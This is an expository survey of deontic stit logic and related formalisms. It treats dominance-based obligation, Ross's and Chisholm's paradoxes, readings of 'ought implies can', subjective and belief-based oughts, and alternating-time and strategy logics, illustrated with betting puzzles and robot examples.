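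The bystander ought to help, because helping is better whether the victim resists (4 against 1) or not (3 against 2). The victim has no duty to resist, because resisting is better if the bystander helps (4 against 3) but worse otherwise (1 against 2), so both of the victim's choices are optimal. According to the ought-to-be thesis, by contrast, the victim ought to resist because resisting is part of the best history, which would be dangerous advice for someone with no reason to expect help.

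Bentzen represents a victim's trust that the bystander will do what is right by deleting every strongly dominated choice from the model and applying the definition again. With "does not help" deleted, resisting dominates not resisting, so the victim ought to resist. Some cases need several rounds of deletion, because one agent must trust another to trust a third party or to trust the first agent in return. Obligations established in one round still hold in later rounds.

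Trust doesn't solve every coordination problem. In another of Bentzen's examples, two friends can each go to town or stay at home. The value is 3 if both go, 2 if both stay and 1 if only one goes. Neither choice dominates the other for either friend, so no choice is deleted and neither friend has a duty to go. But the definition extends to groups by comparing a group's combined choices in each state formed by the agents outside it. The pair's best combined choice is for both to go, so together they ought to see to it that both go. If both stay at home, the pair breaches this duty, although neither friend breaches an individual duty.

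Conversely, a group can fulfil its obligation while every member violates their own. In one of Ruhr University Bochum's exercises, a party has value 1 if Rick or Morty brings wine, or if Rick brings snacks and Morty brings beer, and otherwise it has value 0. Each of them ought to bring wine, because only that guarantees a value of 1 whatever the other does. If Rick brings snacks and Morty brings beer, both violate their individual obligations, but the party still has value 1, so they fulfil their obligation as a pair.

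### Choices with some risk of a bad outcome

In the first gamble, dominance gives the agent no duty to bet or to refrain, whatever the odds and for any winnings above $5. The agent may stake its money on a one-in-a-million chance of $6, or turn down a nearly certain $1,000.

The same lack of guidance arises outside gambling. When the care robot hears the alarm, it can go to the patient, page the nurse or continue on its round. Suppose full recovery is worth 10, lasting damage 6 and death 0, and whether the nurse arrives is a matter of chance.

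| Choice | Values of its histories | Values if the patient might also die after the robot goes |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 10, 6 | 10, 6, 0 |
| Page | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| Continue | 0 | 0 |

In the middle column, going strongly dominates paging, because the worst result of going equals the best result of paging. Going also strongly dominates continuing, so it is the only optimal choice, and the robot ought to see to it that the patient lives. If we add one history on which the robot goes and the patient dies anyway, going no longer dominates paging, since paging might have led to a 6 where going led to a 0. The robot still ought not to continue on its round, but it no longer has a duty to go instead of paging. This holds however improbable the extra history is. Very few real actions are free of bad outcomes, so a detailed model will often contain few duties of this kind.

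Horty defends the theory on the grounds that it treats action like what decision theorists call choice under uncertainty, where the agent has no probabilities. If we know nothing about the odds, it seems right neither to require nor to forbid the first gamble. Bartha notes that the framework cannot represent probabilities, so the defence does not help when we know them. In that case, the obvious change is to rank choices by expected value instead of dominance.

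Dominance should not treat chance outcomes as cases, even though doing so would let it rank more choices. Another of Horty's examples, discussed in work from Ruhr University Bochum, shows why. A student values passing after slacking at 6, passing after studying at 4, failing after slacking at 2 and failing after studying at 0. Slacking is better whether the student passes or fails, so reasoning by cases implies that the student should slack. But this ignores that studying makes passing more likely.

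Horty's definition does not lead to this conclusion, because it counts only other agents' choices as states, and passing is not an agent's choice. It therefore compares {4, 0} for studying with {6, 2} for slacking. Neither set dominates the other, so the definition gives no advice in this case, whereas the alternative gives bad advice.

### Posting the letter or burning it

If every optimal choice guarantees A, then every optimal choice guarantees "A or B", whatever B is. So ⊙[α cstit: the letter is posted] implies ⊙[α cstit: the letter is posted or burned]. But someone who is told to post a letter would not conclude that they ought to post it or burn it. The Danish philosopher Alf Ross drew attention to this kind of inference in 1941, and it is known as Ross's paradox.

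Bentzen sets out the chain of reasoning that makes the conclusion seem dangerous:

1. You must post the letter.
2. So you must post it or burn it.
3. So you may post it or burn it.
4. So you may post it and you may burn it.
5. So you may burn it.

The usual reply is to accept step 2 and reject step 4. In Horty's logic, "you may do A" means only that you have no duty to see to it that A is false, which makes step 4 invalid. An agent who burns the letter meets the weaker obligation in step 2 but breaches the one in step 1. The paradox is then harmless as long as nobody takes a derived obligation for a complete set of instructions. A program that passed on only the formula from step 2 would omit the obligation in step 1.

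Bentzen is not satisfied with this reply, because in ordinary speech "you may post it or burn it" offers a choice. If a worker is allowed to work through July or take a holiday, an employer who says only "you may work through July" has withheld something important. If we want the logic to follow ordinary speech about permission, step 2 looks like the mistake.

Bentzen credits Frank Veltman with the argument that adding the dstit requirement that what is obligatory must not be settled would not generally block step 2. The requirement blocks the inference only if it is settled that the letter will be posted or burned. Normally the letter might also just lie on the desk, so this is not settled, and the agent still ought to see to it that the letter is posted or burned.

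Alan Ross Anderson instead defines a strong permission, under which "you may do A" means that doing A always leads to an acceptable situation. This makes step 4 valid and blocks step 2, but it also lets us infer "you may eat and hit the waiter" from "you may eat". Bentzen proposes applying obligation and permission to action types instead of sentences.

### Where the values come from

Bartha's main criticism is that the framework emphasises utilitarian theories of ethics. It gives each history a single value, the same for every agent, and derives all duties from the ranking. The gambling problem doesn't fit this assumption well. If the bookmaker's money counts as much as the gambler's, the total is the same on every history, so all histories are equally good and there is no counterexample. Bartha suggests replacing it with a decision to ban or allow research that might bring cheap energy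 to everyone or might end in a nuclear disaster. The logical point still holds, but the original example works only if value is measured by the gambler's own interests.

A single ranking also cannot represent a prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent does best individually by making a choice that leaves everyone worse off if they all make it. Bartha proposes letting the value of a history vary from agent to agent and allowing preferences that leave some histories unranked. Deontic logicians could then model contractarian theories of ethics, which base duties on what agents with different interests could agree to.

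The logic can be separated from this view of ethics. In their 2019 paper on "neutral" models, van Berkel and Lyon replace the values with a list, for each agent and moment, of choices marked as ideal. Each list must contain at least one choice, and an agent ought to see to whatever every one of its ideal choices guarantees. They prove that the same formulas are valid in these models as in models with values and dominance.

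A modeller can reproduce the marks at a single moment by assigning the value 1 to every history on which all agents make ideal choices, and 0 to every other history. An ideal choice then leads to 1 if everyone else also chooses ideally, whereas a non-ideal choice always leads to 0. The ideal choices strongly dominate the rest, so they are the optimal ones. The general laws of ⊙ therefore do not commit anyone to utilitarianism, since that commitment depends on what the modeller takes the numbers to stand for.

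These 0s and 1s have to be reassigned at each moment. Van Berkel and Lyon show that two values are too few if each history keeps the same value at every moment. Suppose an agent ought to fly to visit an aunt and, if it does not fly, ought at least to phone her. If flying is worth 10, staying and phoning 4, and staying without phoning 0, the agent ought to fly, and once it has missed the plane it ought to phone, because that is the best option left. If flying is worth 1 and everything else 0, all the histories that remain after the plane has left have the same value, so the agent no longer has a duty to phone.

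### Obligations without values

van Berkel and Lyon (2020), in *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, go further and make even the conditions on ideal choices optional. They wrote the paper for a 2020 conference on deontic logic, although the preprint dates from April 2026. In their models each agent α has a set of ideal histories at each moment m, which the modeller simply stipulates. O_α A is true at m if A is true on all of them. The set is the same whichever history through m we start from, and by default nothing else is required. The ideal histories do not even have to pass through m, so an agent can fall short of an ideal that is out of reach.

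The modeller can then add any of four conditions:

- **Consistency:** there is at least one ideal history.
- **Reach:** all ideal histories pass through m.
- **Whole choices:** if one history in a choice of α's is ideal, so is every other history in that choice.
- **One ideal choice:** there is at least one choice of α's in which every history is ideal. (Unless "reach" also holds, α may not have this choice at m.)

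The first three together give the same logic as ⊙. In particular, "whole choices" removes the difference between "it ought to be the case for α that A" and "α ought to see to it that A".

Suppose a hospital takes the patient's full recovery as the robot's ideal. The only ideal history is h₁, on which the robot goes to the bedside and the patient recovers fully. This satisfies "consistency" and "reach", and O_robot(the patient recovers fully) is true. But the robot cannot see to it that the patient recovers fully, because going to the bedside may instead lead to h₂, on which the patient suffers lasting damage. If the hospital adds "whole choices", h₂ must also be ideal. The robot is then obligated only to see to it that the patient lives, which it can do.

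Anyone who stipulates ideals has to supply them for every agent at every moment, and nothing in the model explains why they are ideal or keeps them consistent with each other over time. By contrast, a single assignment of values to histories yields the obligations of all agents at all moments.

### Ten meanings of "ought implies can"

Philosophers commonly hold that nobody is obligated to do what they cannot do, but they disagree about what "can" means. Van Berkel and Lyon collect ten readings from the literature and identify which conditions on the ideal histories make the principle valid under each. In the five rows marked with an asterisk, "obligation" means one that could be breached. For "control", this means that α can see to it that A is false, and for the other four it means only that A is false on some history through m.

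| "Can" means | If α has an obligation that A, then | Conditions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Logical possibility | α has no obligation that ¬A | consistency |
| Actual possibility | ◇A | consistency, reach |
| Ability | ◇[α cstit: A] | reach, one ideal choice |
| Violability* | ◇¬A | none |
| Ability to refrain* | ◇[α cstit: ¬[α cstit: A]] | none |
| Opportunity* | ◇A and ◇¬A | consistency, reach |
| Ability and opportunity* | ◇[α cstit: A] and ◇¬A | reach, one ideal choice |
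| Control* | ◇[α cstit: A] and ◇[α cstit: ¬A] | reach, one ideal choice |
| Normative possibility | O_α ◇A | none |
| Normative ability | O_α ◇[α cstit: A] | whole choices |

"One ideal choice" implies "consistency", so anyone who accepts the ability reading must also accept the readings in terms of actual and logical possibility. Normative ability, the view that an agent's duties *ought* to be within its power, is independent of all three readings. It can hold even when an agent has obligations that it cannot in fact meet.

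The rows with asterisks are less informative than they look. Violability holds by definition, because the obligation includes the requirement that it could be breached. The ability to refrain follows almost as directly, because if A is false on some history, α's choice on that history does not guarantee A. Van Berkel and Lyon acknowledge that building this requirement into the obligation may seem ad hoc.

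Some philosophers reject even the first row. E. J. Lemmon did so because he thought that a person in a genuine moral dilemma could have an obligation that A and an obligation that ¬A. Dropping "consistency" allows this, but it also makes everything obligatory whenever obligations conflict. There are then no ideal histories, so every statement is vacuously true on all of them. An agent who had made two conflicting promises would therefore be obligated to do anything, including burn down a house. A useful logic of dilemmas would have to change the definition of O_α as well as the conditions.

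Horty's operator satisfies the ability reading, and the proof is short when there are finitely many choices. At least one choice is optimal, and if ⊙[α cstit: A] is true, that choice guarantees A, so α is able to see to it that A. This ability is only causal, so the robot can be obligated to open the door even though it cannot tell which of the two buttons opens it.

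## Obligations when the agent is uncertain or must act again later

The robot at the door with two buttons can meet its obligation only by luck. The dominance definition of ⊙ allows this because it ranks the agent's choices at the moment the agent is actually in, whether or not the agent can tell which moment that is. It also treats the agent's own later choices like chance, since both only divide the histories that a present choice leaves open.

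### Three bets on a hidden coin

Horty uses three betting puzzles to show what goes wrong when the agent is uncertain. As Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019) describe them in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*, someone has placed a coin on a table and hidden it from the agent, who can bet heads, bet tails or refrain. A correct bet wins €10 and a wrong one wins nothing. The puzzles differ only in what the agent gets for refraining, which is €5, €10 or nothing.

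| | Bet heads | Bet tails | Refrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| m₁ (the coin lies heads up) | 10 | 0 | 5, 10 or 0 |
| m₂ (the coin lies tails up) | 0 | 10 | 5, 10 or 0 |

If refraining pays €5, the only optimal choice is to bet heads at m₁ and tails at m₂. The agent bets in both cases, so ⊙[α cstit: α bets] is true at both moments. Since the agent knows it is at one of them, it knows that it ought to bet, although either bet might lose. The payoffs are the same as in the gamble where a $5 stake could become $10 or nothing, but there the same definition implied no duty to bet or to refrain. The only difference is that the coin now lands before the bet instead of after it, which should not matter to an agent who cannot see the coin.

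If refraining pays €10, the agent surely ought to refrain, because that guarantees as much as a winning bet. But betting heads is just as good as refraining at m₁, and betting tails is just as good at m₂. The optimal choices at each moment therefore include a bet, so ⊙[α cstit: α does not bet] is false.

If refraining pays nothing, the winning bet is the only optimal choice at each moment, so the agent knows that it ought to win. This knowledge is useless because it doesn't help the agent choose between the bets. The robot at the door has the same problem.

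### Comparing options across moments

Betting heads yields 10 at m₁ and 0 at m₂, and an agent who cannot tell these moments apart should consider both values. The two main repairs account for both in different ways.

Horty and Pacuit compare action types, such as "bet heads". One type is at least as good as another if it does at least as well at every moment the agent cannot rule out. The agent ought to knowingly see to it that A, written ⊙[α kstit: A], if every optimal type guarantees A at all those moments.

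Horty and Pacuit argue that a theory of knowledge, action and obligation needs action types. Broersen and Ramírez Abarca (2018), in *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types*, disagree. They keep ⊙ as an objective ought and add a subjective one. In their models, what an agent can or cannot distinguish are pairs m/h instead of moments. Betting heads at m₁ is indistinguishable from betting heads at m₂, but distinguishable from betting tails at either moment. The definition then has three steps:

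1. For a choice K at m, the counterpart of K at m′ is the set of histories h′ through m′ such that the agent cannot distinguish m′/h′ from m/h, for some h in K.
2. K′ is subjectively at least as good as K if the counterpart of K′ is at least as good as the counterpart of K at every moment that the agent cannot rule out. (If other agents are choosing too, the comparison again goes state by state.)
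3. The agent subjectively ought to see to it that A if A is true throughout all the counterparts of every subjectively optimal choice.

| Refraining pays | Objective ought | Subjective ought |
|---|---|---|
| €5 | bet | no duty to bet or to refrain |
| €10 | no duty to bet or to refrain | refrain |
| nothing | win | bet, but no duty to win |

Neither the objective nor the subjective ought implies the other. When refraining pays €10, the agent has a subjective duty to refrain but no objective one. When refraining pays nothing, the agent has an objective duty to win but no subjective one. According to Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, the version with action types solves the puzzles in almost the same way.

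The last row of the table differs from their paper, which lists refraining as subjectively optimal even when it pays nothing. Refraining is not optimal by their definition, because betting heads does better at m₁ and equally well at m₂. The agent therefore has a subjective duty to bet, but no duty to bet on a particular side. Their conclusion about winning still holds, and the 2018 version does not have this error because its agent has no option to refrain.

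Their objections to action types are mostly technical. In Horty's models an agent's knowledge depends only on the moment, so an agent who is betting heads doesn't know that it is betting heads. The models also require that moments an agent cannot tell apart offer the same types, and expressing this takes infinitely many axioms. It is an open problem whether a finite set would suffice if formulas could mention the types directly. The logic of objective and subjective oughts has a complete set of axioms, but the completeness proof uses models in which each history has two values, one for each kind of ought, and Ramírez Abarca and Broersen concede that they have no philosophical grounds for this.

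The subjective ought may not eliminate types entirely, because the modeller must still decide which choice at m₂ counts as doing the same thing as a given choice at m₁.

### What an agent can knowingly do

All these oughts imply that the agent is causally able to comply. They differ on whether the agent can comply knowingly.

The objective ought does not imply that the agent can knowingly do what it ought to do. When refraining pays nothing, the agent objectively ought to win, but there is no history on which it knows that it is winning. In symbols, ⊙[α cstit: A] does not imply ◇K_α[α cstit: A], where K_α means "α knows that".

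The subjective ought does imply it. If the agent has finitely many choices, at least one choice K is subjectively optimal. For any history h in K, every pair that the agent cannot distinguish from m/h lies in a counterpart of K, and A is true throughout those counterparts. So on h the agent knows that A.

With action types, the answer depends on how we express "can knowingly". If an agent ought to see to it knowingly that A, it could do so by executing an optimal type, so ◇[α kstit: A] is true. But ◇K_α[α cstit: A] can be false, even for refraining when refraining pays €10, because in Horty's models the agent never knows which of its choices it is making.

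The subjective ought has its own drawback. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen assume that agents never know more than their own choices guarantee, so an agent cannot know what another agent is choosing at the same moment. If it did, its own choice would guarantee the other agent's action, which the independence of agents rules out unless the result is already settled.

### Acting on beliefs and odds

The subjective ought often gives no guidance because it compares options without using probabilities. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, take an example from the film *The Verdict*. A patient needs surgery, but the anaesthetic is deadly to anyone who has eaten in the past eight hours. The patient ate a full meal an hour before admission, but the chart is wrong about this. The doctor gives the anaesthetic and the patient dies.

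| | Give the anaesthetic | Withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Empty stomach | 1 | 0 |
| Full stomach | −1 | 0 |

Objectively, the doctor ought to have withheld the anaesthetic. Subjectively, she had no duty either way, since giving it is better in one row and worse in the other. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen add an ought based on the agent's beliefs, under which an agent ought to see to whatever all the choices with the highest expected value guarantee. If the doctor thinks the stomach is empty with probability p, giving the anaesthetic has an expected value of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, so she ought to give it if p is above ½. She did what she ought to have done given her beliefs, and they consider this a good reason to excuse her. This ought also implies that the agent can knowingly comply.

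Expected value depends on the size of the numbers, not only their order. If the patient's death counted as −100 instead of −1, the doctor would need to be more than 99% sure that the stomach was empty.

The belief-based ought can also contradict the subjective one. In a variation on the example, if the patient's stomach is empty, giving the anaesthetic is worth 2 and withholding it is worth 1; if it is full, both are worth 0. Giving it is never worse and sometimes better, so the doctor subjectively ought to give it. But the belief-based ought depends on the expected value of each choice, calculated from probabilities conditional on her making that choice. Suppose she considers an empty stomach 10% likely if she gives the anaesthetic and 90% likely if she withholds it. Giving it is then worth 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and withholding it 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so under the belief-based definition she ought to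 withhold it, even though her choice cannot change whether the patient has already eaten. Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should treat its own choice as evidence in this way, most famously in Newcomb's problem.

### Obligations to perform named actions

*From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) also uses expected value, but in its system, Deontic Action Model Logic, obligations are to perform named actions. "The agent ought to do a, given φ" is true if the agent can do a, φ is true afterwards, and no other available action has a higher expected value. All situations the agent considers possible have equal weight.

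Cignarale applies the logic to a well-known puzzle about ten miners trapped in one of two shafts, A or B. Rescuers don't know which shaft the miners are in, and have enough sandbags to block only one against a flood. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten miners, blocking the wrong one saves none, and blocking neither saves nine. Blocking either shaft has an expected value of (10 + 0)/2 = 5, which is less than nine, so the rescuers ought to block neither. Dominance would give them no such duty, because blocking a shaft might save one more life than blocking neither.

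Because the weights are equal, the verdict depends on how finely the modeller describes the situation. If the modeller distinguished ten places in shaft A where the miners might be but only one in shaft B, blocking A would have an expected value of 100/11, or about 9.1, and the rescuers ought to block A. Cignarale plans to add explicit probabilities, which would remove this problem.

The result for ties is harder to accept. In the betting puzzle where refraining pays €5, all three actions have an expected value of 5, so the agent ought to bet heads, ought to bet tails and ought to refrain. Cignarale regards several conflicting obligations as a normal feature of deontic logics. But an agent with three equally good options does not seem to face a conflict, and "may" would describe its position better than "ought".

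One of Cignarale's axioms for the logic needs a correction. It makes "the agent ought to do a, given not-φ" equivalent to "the agent can do a, and it is not the case that the agent ought to do a, given φ". Blocking shaft A is not the best action, so the second statement is true whenever the rescuers can block A. The axiom then implies an obligation to block A, which the definition rules out. The axiom would be correct if the second statement also required a to be one of the best actions.

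In another of Cignarale's examples, Alice must choose between two drugs for a patient. One almost always works unless the patient is allergic to it, in which case it never does. The other works 40% of the time. Bethany knows that the patient is allergic, but Alice doesn't. For Alice, the expected values are 50 and 40, so she ought to give the drug that will fail. If she knew about the allergy, the values would be 0 and 40. Cignarale derives that Bethany ought to inform Alice, given that an informed Alice ought to give the other drug. But without this condition, Bethany also ought to say nothing. Her expected value is (0 + 40)/2 = 20 whether or not she speaks, because the logic averages over both drugs without predicting which one Alice will give.

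### Professor Procrastinate

An agent's own later choices raise a similar question about prediction. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter introduced the example of Professor Procrastinate in 1986. He is the best person to review a book. If he accepts the invitation, he will be able to write the review, but he would keep putting it off and never write it. If he declines, someone less qualified will review the book. Suppose that accepting and writing is worth 10, declining 5, and accepting without writing 0.

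Actualists hold that the professor ought to decline, because if he accepted, he would not write the review. Possibilists hold that he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course open to him. Both answers have awkward consequences. Under actualism, the professor escapes a duty through his own laziness, and actualists must also explain how he can be obligated to accept and write but not to accept. Possibilists advise him to accept and write, but if he accepts and then doesn't write, the result is the worst outcome.

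The ordinary dominance ought supports neither side. Accepting can lead to histories worth 10 or 0, and declining leads to 5, so neither choice dominates the other. The values match those in the $5 gamble, with the professor's future decision in place of the coin.

"Strategic Oughts", a chapter of Horty's *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001), extends the theory to longer periods and applies it to this debate. A strategy, called a policy in reinforcement learning, is a function that assigns to each moment one of the agent's choices at that moment. Each strategy leaves open the histories on which the agent follows it throughout, and we can rank strategies by the values of these histories. The agent strategically ought to see to whatever every optimal strategy guarantees.

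The professor has three strategies: accept and write (10), accept and not write (0), or decline (5). The best strategy guarantees that he accepts and writes the review, so he strategically ought to do both. This agrees with the possibilists. It also corrects the comparison with the coin, because whether he writes the review is now up to him.

The strategic ought leaves open what he should do today if he isn't going to follow the best strategy. The answer depends on what we put into the model:

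- If we include only today's choice, he again has no duty either way.
- If we include the later choice but delete the option of writing, because he will never take it, the remaining values are 0 and 5, and he ought to decline.
- If we delete the option of not writing, as Bentzen deletes the dominated choices of agents who can be trusted, he ought to accept.

Actualists and possibilists therefore disagree about whether to treat a person's predictable failures as fixed facts, and this can't be resolved by ranking strategies. Actualists also need a rule that selects, for each choice, the history that would have followed it. A tree of moments doesn't contain such a rule, so the modeller would have to add one. If the professor declines, for example, nothing in the tree determines whether he would have written the review if he had accepted.

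### Chisholm's four sentences

People also need to know what to do after they have failed to do what they ought. An obligation that applies only when someone has breached another obligation is called contrary-to-duty. Chisholm showed in 1963 that the deontic logics of the time could not handle such obligations. Pasotti (2015), in *Chisholm's Paradox in Action Deontic Logics*, discusses his example, which consists of four sentences:

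1. A certain man ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

The sentences seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. Let g stand for "he goes" and t for "he tells them". In standard deontic logic, which defines an obligation as what is true in all ideal worlds, the direct translation is ◯g, ◯(g → t), ¬g → ◯¬t and ¬g. The first two formulas imply ◯t and the last two imply ◯¬t, which are inconsistent in that logic. Translating sentence 2 as g → ◯t avoids the conflict but makes the sentence redundant, because it then follows from sentence 4. Translating sentence 3 as ◯(¬g → ¬t) also avoids the conflict, but it then follows from sentence 1.

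In 1993 Bartha proposed a stit version in which α ought to see to it that A if it is settled that there is wrongdoing unless α sees to it that A. Pasotti objects that this avoids the contradiction but can leave the man with the wrong obligation. For example, suppose he can go or stay, and tell or not tell, at a single moment, and only going and telling avoids wrongdoing. In Bartha's translation, all four of Chisholm's sentences are then true on the history where he stays and does not tell. But on that history he ought to tell his neighbours he is coming, and he has no obligation to refrain from telling them.

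This happens because the obligation is the same on every history through a moment, so it cannot depend on what the man is choosing at that moment. The ⊙ operator has the same property. We can avoid the problem by placing the two decisions at successive moments. Suppose the values are as follows:

| | Tells | Does not tell |
|---|---|---|
| Goes | 10 | 8 |
| Stays | 0 | 4 |

If he decides first whether to go, he ought to go, since both histories on which he goes are better than both on which he stays. He then ought to phone and tell them if he has set out, and ought not to if he has stayed at home. The conflicting obligations never hold at the same moment, so there is no contradiction. Pasotti accepts that Horty's approach solves the puzzle easily, but finds the solution somewhat trivial because the modeller has already put the ranking of good, mediocre and bad outcomes into the values.

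The solution also depends on the order of events. As Pasotti notes, Chisholm's story makes most sense if the man should tell his neighbours before he goes. In that order, telling them leaves open histories worth 10 and 0, and not telling them leaves open histories worth 8 and 4. Neither choice dominates the other, so he has no duty either way. He is in Professor Procrastinate's position, because the best strategy is to tell them and go, but if he is going to stay at home he had better not tell them.

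Successive moments don't help when both duties concern a single act. In James Forrester's puzzle of the gentle murderer, it is forbidden to kill, but anyone who kills ought to do so gently. If the killer chooses whether and how to kill at the same moment, there is no later moment at which the killing is settled and its manner is still open, so ⊙ yields only the duty not to kill. Horty's book has a separate operator for conditional obligations, which can express the duty to kill gently if one kills by comparing choices only on the histories where the killing happens.

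Finally, the man's later obligations do not reflect the duty he broke, because once he has stayed at home instead of going, ⊙ ranks only the options he has left. Some logicians add a basic statement, "there has been a violation", which stays true forever once it becomes true. Pasotti points out that a single such statement cannot distinguish worse histories from better ones after the first violation, since it is true on all of them. The modeller needs several, one for each kind of wrong.

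### Duties that last until they are discharged

Many duties continue over time. *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (Rong and Ding, 2025) combines stit and obligation with the temporal operators X ("next") and U ("until"). As in van Berkel and Lyon's neutral models, the obligations (written O_α) come from choices that the modeller marks. Rong and Ding prove that their axioms are complete and that a computer can decide whether any given formula is valid.

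One of their examples is a borrower who has to pay interest every year until the loan is repaid:

O_α[α cstit: interest is paid] U (the loan is repaid)

The formula captures most of the duty, but it implies that the borrower eventually repays the loan, because "φ until ψ" requires ψ to come true. On a history where the borrower never repays, the formula is false, although the duty to pay interest should continue indefinitely. A modeller can fix this by adding "or the duty holds at every later moment".

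If the duty to repay the loan has no deadline, the borrower is not in breach at any particular moment, since they might still repay it later. Pasotti makes the same point about a duty to clean one's room, which a person can put off forever. With the X operator, a modeller can set a deadline a fixed number of steps ahead.

The logic can also represent an agent's power to create duties. If someone offers to sell α a phone, α can accept and thereby see to it that, at the next moment, α ought to pay and the seller ought to hand over the phone. The formula needs the next-moment operator X because nobody can change an agent's present obligations.

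Rong and Ding acknowledge that their logic has no principle about how duties persist. If a borrower ought to pay interest today and doesn't, their axioms allow that the borrower has no duty to pay tomorrow. The "until" formula excludes this only because the modeller has asserted that formula as a premise. They cite a 2008 logic by Broersen and Brunel that has principles for carrying unmet obligations forward, but only for a single agent. For several agents, Rong and Ding suggest representing rights as tokens that agents keep by default and can transfer to one another.

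## Alternating-time and strategy logics, and the norms added to them

Professor Procrastinate's duty depended on a whole strategy rather than a single choice. Computer scientists who verify systems of interacting programs start from strategies. Their best-known logic for this is alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman introduced in 1997. It extends the branching-time logic CTL, replacing "on some path" and "on every path" with statements about what a group of agents can enforce.

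### Games played one step at a time

ATL formulas describe concurrent game structures. As Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann (2026), in *I Would If I Could*, define it, such a structure has four parts:

- a finite set of states,
- a label for each state, which lists the basic statements that are true there,
- for each agent at each state, a non-empty set of available actions, and
- a function that gives the next state for every state and every combination of actions, one per agent.

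A "state" here is a condition of the whole system, not the other agents' combined choice, as it was in the definition of dominance. All agents act at once, and their actions together determine the next state. A path is an infinite sequence of states that the agents can produce this way. Unlike a moment on a history, a state can recur on a path, but we can always unfold the structure into a tree in which each path becomes a history.

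A joint strategy for a group A gives each member an action at every state. (If the agents have memory, the action may depend on all the states so far. For ATL this makes no difference, provided that the agents can see which state they are in.) The operator ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ then works as follows:

- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ is true at q if A has a joint strategy such that, on every path from q that the strategy allows, φ is true at the next state.
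- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G φ is true at q if A has a joint strategy such that φ is true now and at every later state on all those paths.
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(φ U ψ) is true at q if A has a joint strategy such that φ U ψ is true on all those paths.

The ATL operator for the empty group, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩, amounts to CTL's "on every path", and the operator for the group of all agents amounts to "on some path". The operators for the groups in between have no counterpart in CTL, and they let ATL distinguish the ward where the robot could have saved the patient from the ward where it was locked in its dock, which CTL\* could not do. Jamroga (2004), in *Using Multiple Models of Reality*, observes that game models of this kind usually assume the worst possible response from everyone else, so they help an agent to play "safer rather than brilliant".

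Suppose two robots, a and b, have to cover two rooms, one robot in each. From the starting state, each goes to room 1 or room 2, and they move simultaneously.

| | b goes to room 1 | b goes to room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a goes to room 1 | not covered | covered |
| a goes to room 2 | covered | not covered |

Both robots go to room 1. At the starting state, ⟨⟨a, b⟩⟩X covered is true, because they could have split up. But ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X covered and ⟨⟨b⟩⟩X covered are both false, because neither robot could have guaranteed cover alone when the other might pick the same room.

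### What a group can do and what it is doing

Whether an ATL formula is true at a state doesn't depend on which path the system then takes. At the starting state, ATL can therefore describe what the two robots can do, but not that both are now heading for room 1. Canavotto (2020), in *Where Responsibility Takes You*, considers this a shortcoming, because judgments of responsibility are about what agents actually did. Stit formulas can express both what agents do and what they could have done. On the history where both robots go to room 1, [{a, b} cstit: X ¬covered] is true, and so is ◇[{a, b} cstit: X covered].

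ATL formulas also cannot mention actions. *Changing the Rules of the Game* (Galimullin, Gladyshev and colleagues, 2025) compares two structures with two agents each. In the first, the system moves to its other state only if the agents choose the same action, and in the second, only if they choose different actions. Every ATL formula has the same truth value in both structures. A modeller can partly get around this by adding the latest actions to the label of the state they lead to, as *On Qualitative Preference in Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Strategy Contexts* (Guelev, 2026) does. Formulas can then mention an action one step after the agents took it.

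In spite of these differences, ATL fits inside stit. Broersen, Herzig and Troquard (2006), in *Embedding Alternating-time Temporal Logic in Strategic STIT Logic of Agency*, translate every ATL formula into strategic stit, the version that Horty extended with strategies. They translate ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ as ◇ₛ[A scstit: X φ], with φ translated in the same way. This is true if A has a strategy such that X φ is true on every history that the strategy allows. A basic statement p becomes □p, because p may vary between the histories through a moment in stit but not between the paths through a state in ATL. The translation needs two assumptions that stit normally leaves open:

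1. The moments on each history are ordered like the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on.
2. The choices of all the agents together determine the next moment.

Given these, an ATL formula is satisfiable if and only if its translation is.

The second assumption excludes chance, but a modeller can bring chance back as an extra agent called "nature". Broersen and colleagues consider the assumption harmless for this reason, which is right for statements about ability but not for obligations. Horty's dominance treats the other agents' choices as separate cases, so once nature is an agent, passing and failing become cases too, and the student who can study or slack ought to slack after all. A ranking of choices in a concurrent game structure therefore has to leave nature out of the cases.

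The embedding also covers only ability. A history does not determine which strategy an agent is following, since two strategies can agree at every moment along it and differ elsewhere. So "A is carrying out a strategy that guarantees φ" has no truth value at a moment and a history, and ◇ₛ[A scstit: φ] has to be a single operator that we cannot split into ◇ₛ and [A scstit: φ].

### Holding the other robot's strategy fixed

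Given that b went to room 1, a would have covered both rooms by going to room 2. The ATL formulas don't express this, so they might seem to excuse both robots. To express it, we have to hold b's strategy fixed, which requires a name for that strategy.

Guelev describes this as the main difference between ATL, where strategies stay implicit, and strategy logic, which has variables for them. Krishnendu Chatterjee, Henzinger and Nir Piterman introduced strategy logic in 2007, and Fabio Mogavero, Aniello Murano and Moshe Vardi gave a more general version in 2010. The formula for the two rooms is

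∃x (a, x)(b, y) X covered

It means that there is a strategy x such that if a follows x and b follows y, both rooms are covered at the next state. If y stands for b's actual strategy, "go to room 1", the formula is true, because x can be "go to room 2". The corresponding formula for b, with a's strategy fixed, is also true. (It doesn't follow that both should have switched, since room 1 would then have been empty.)

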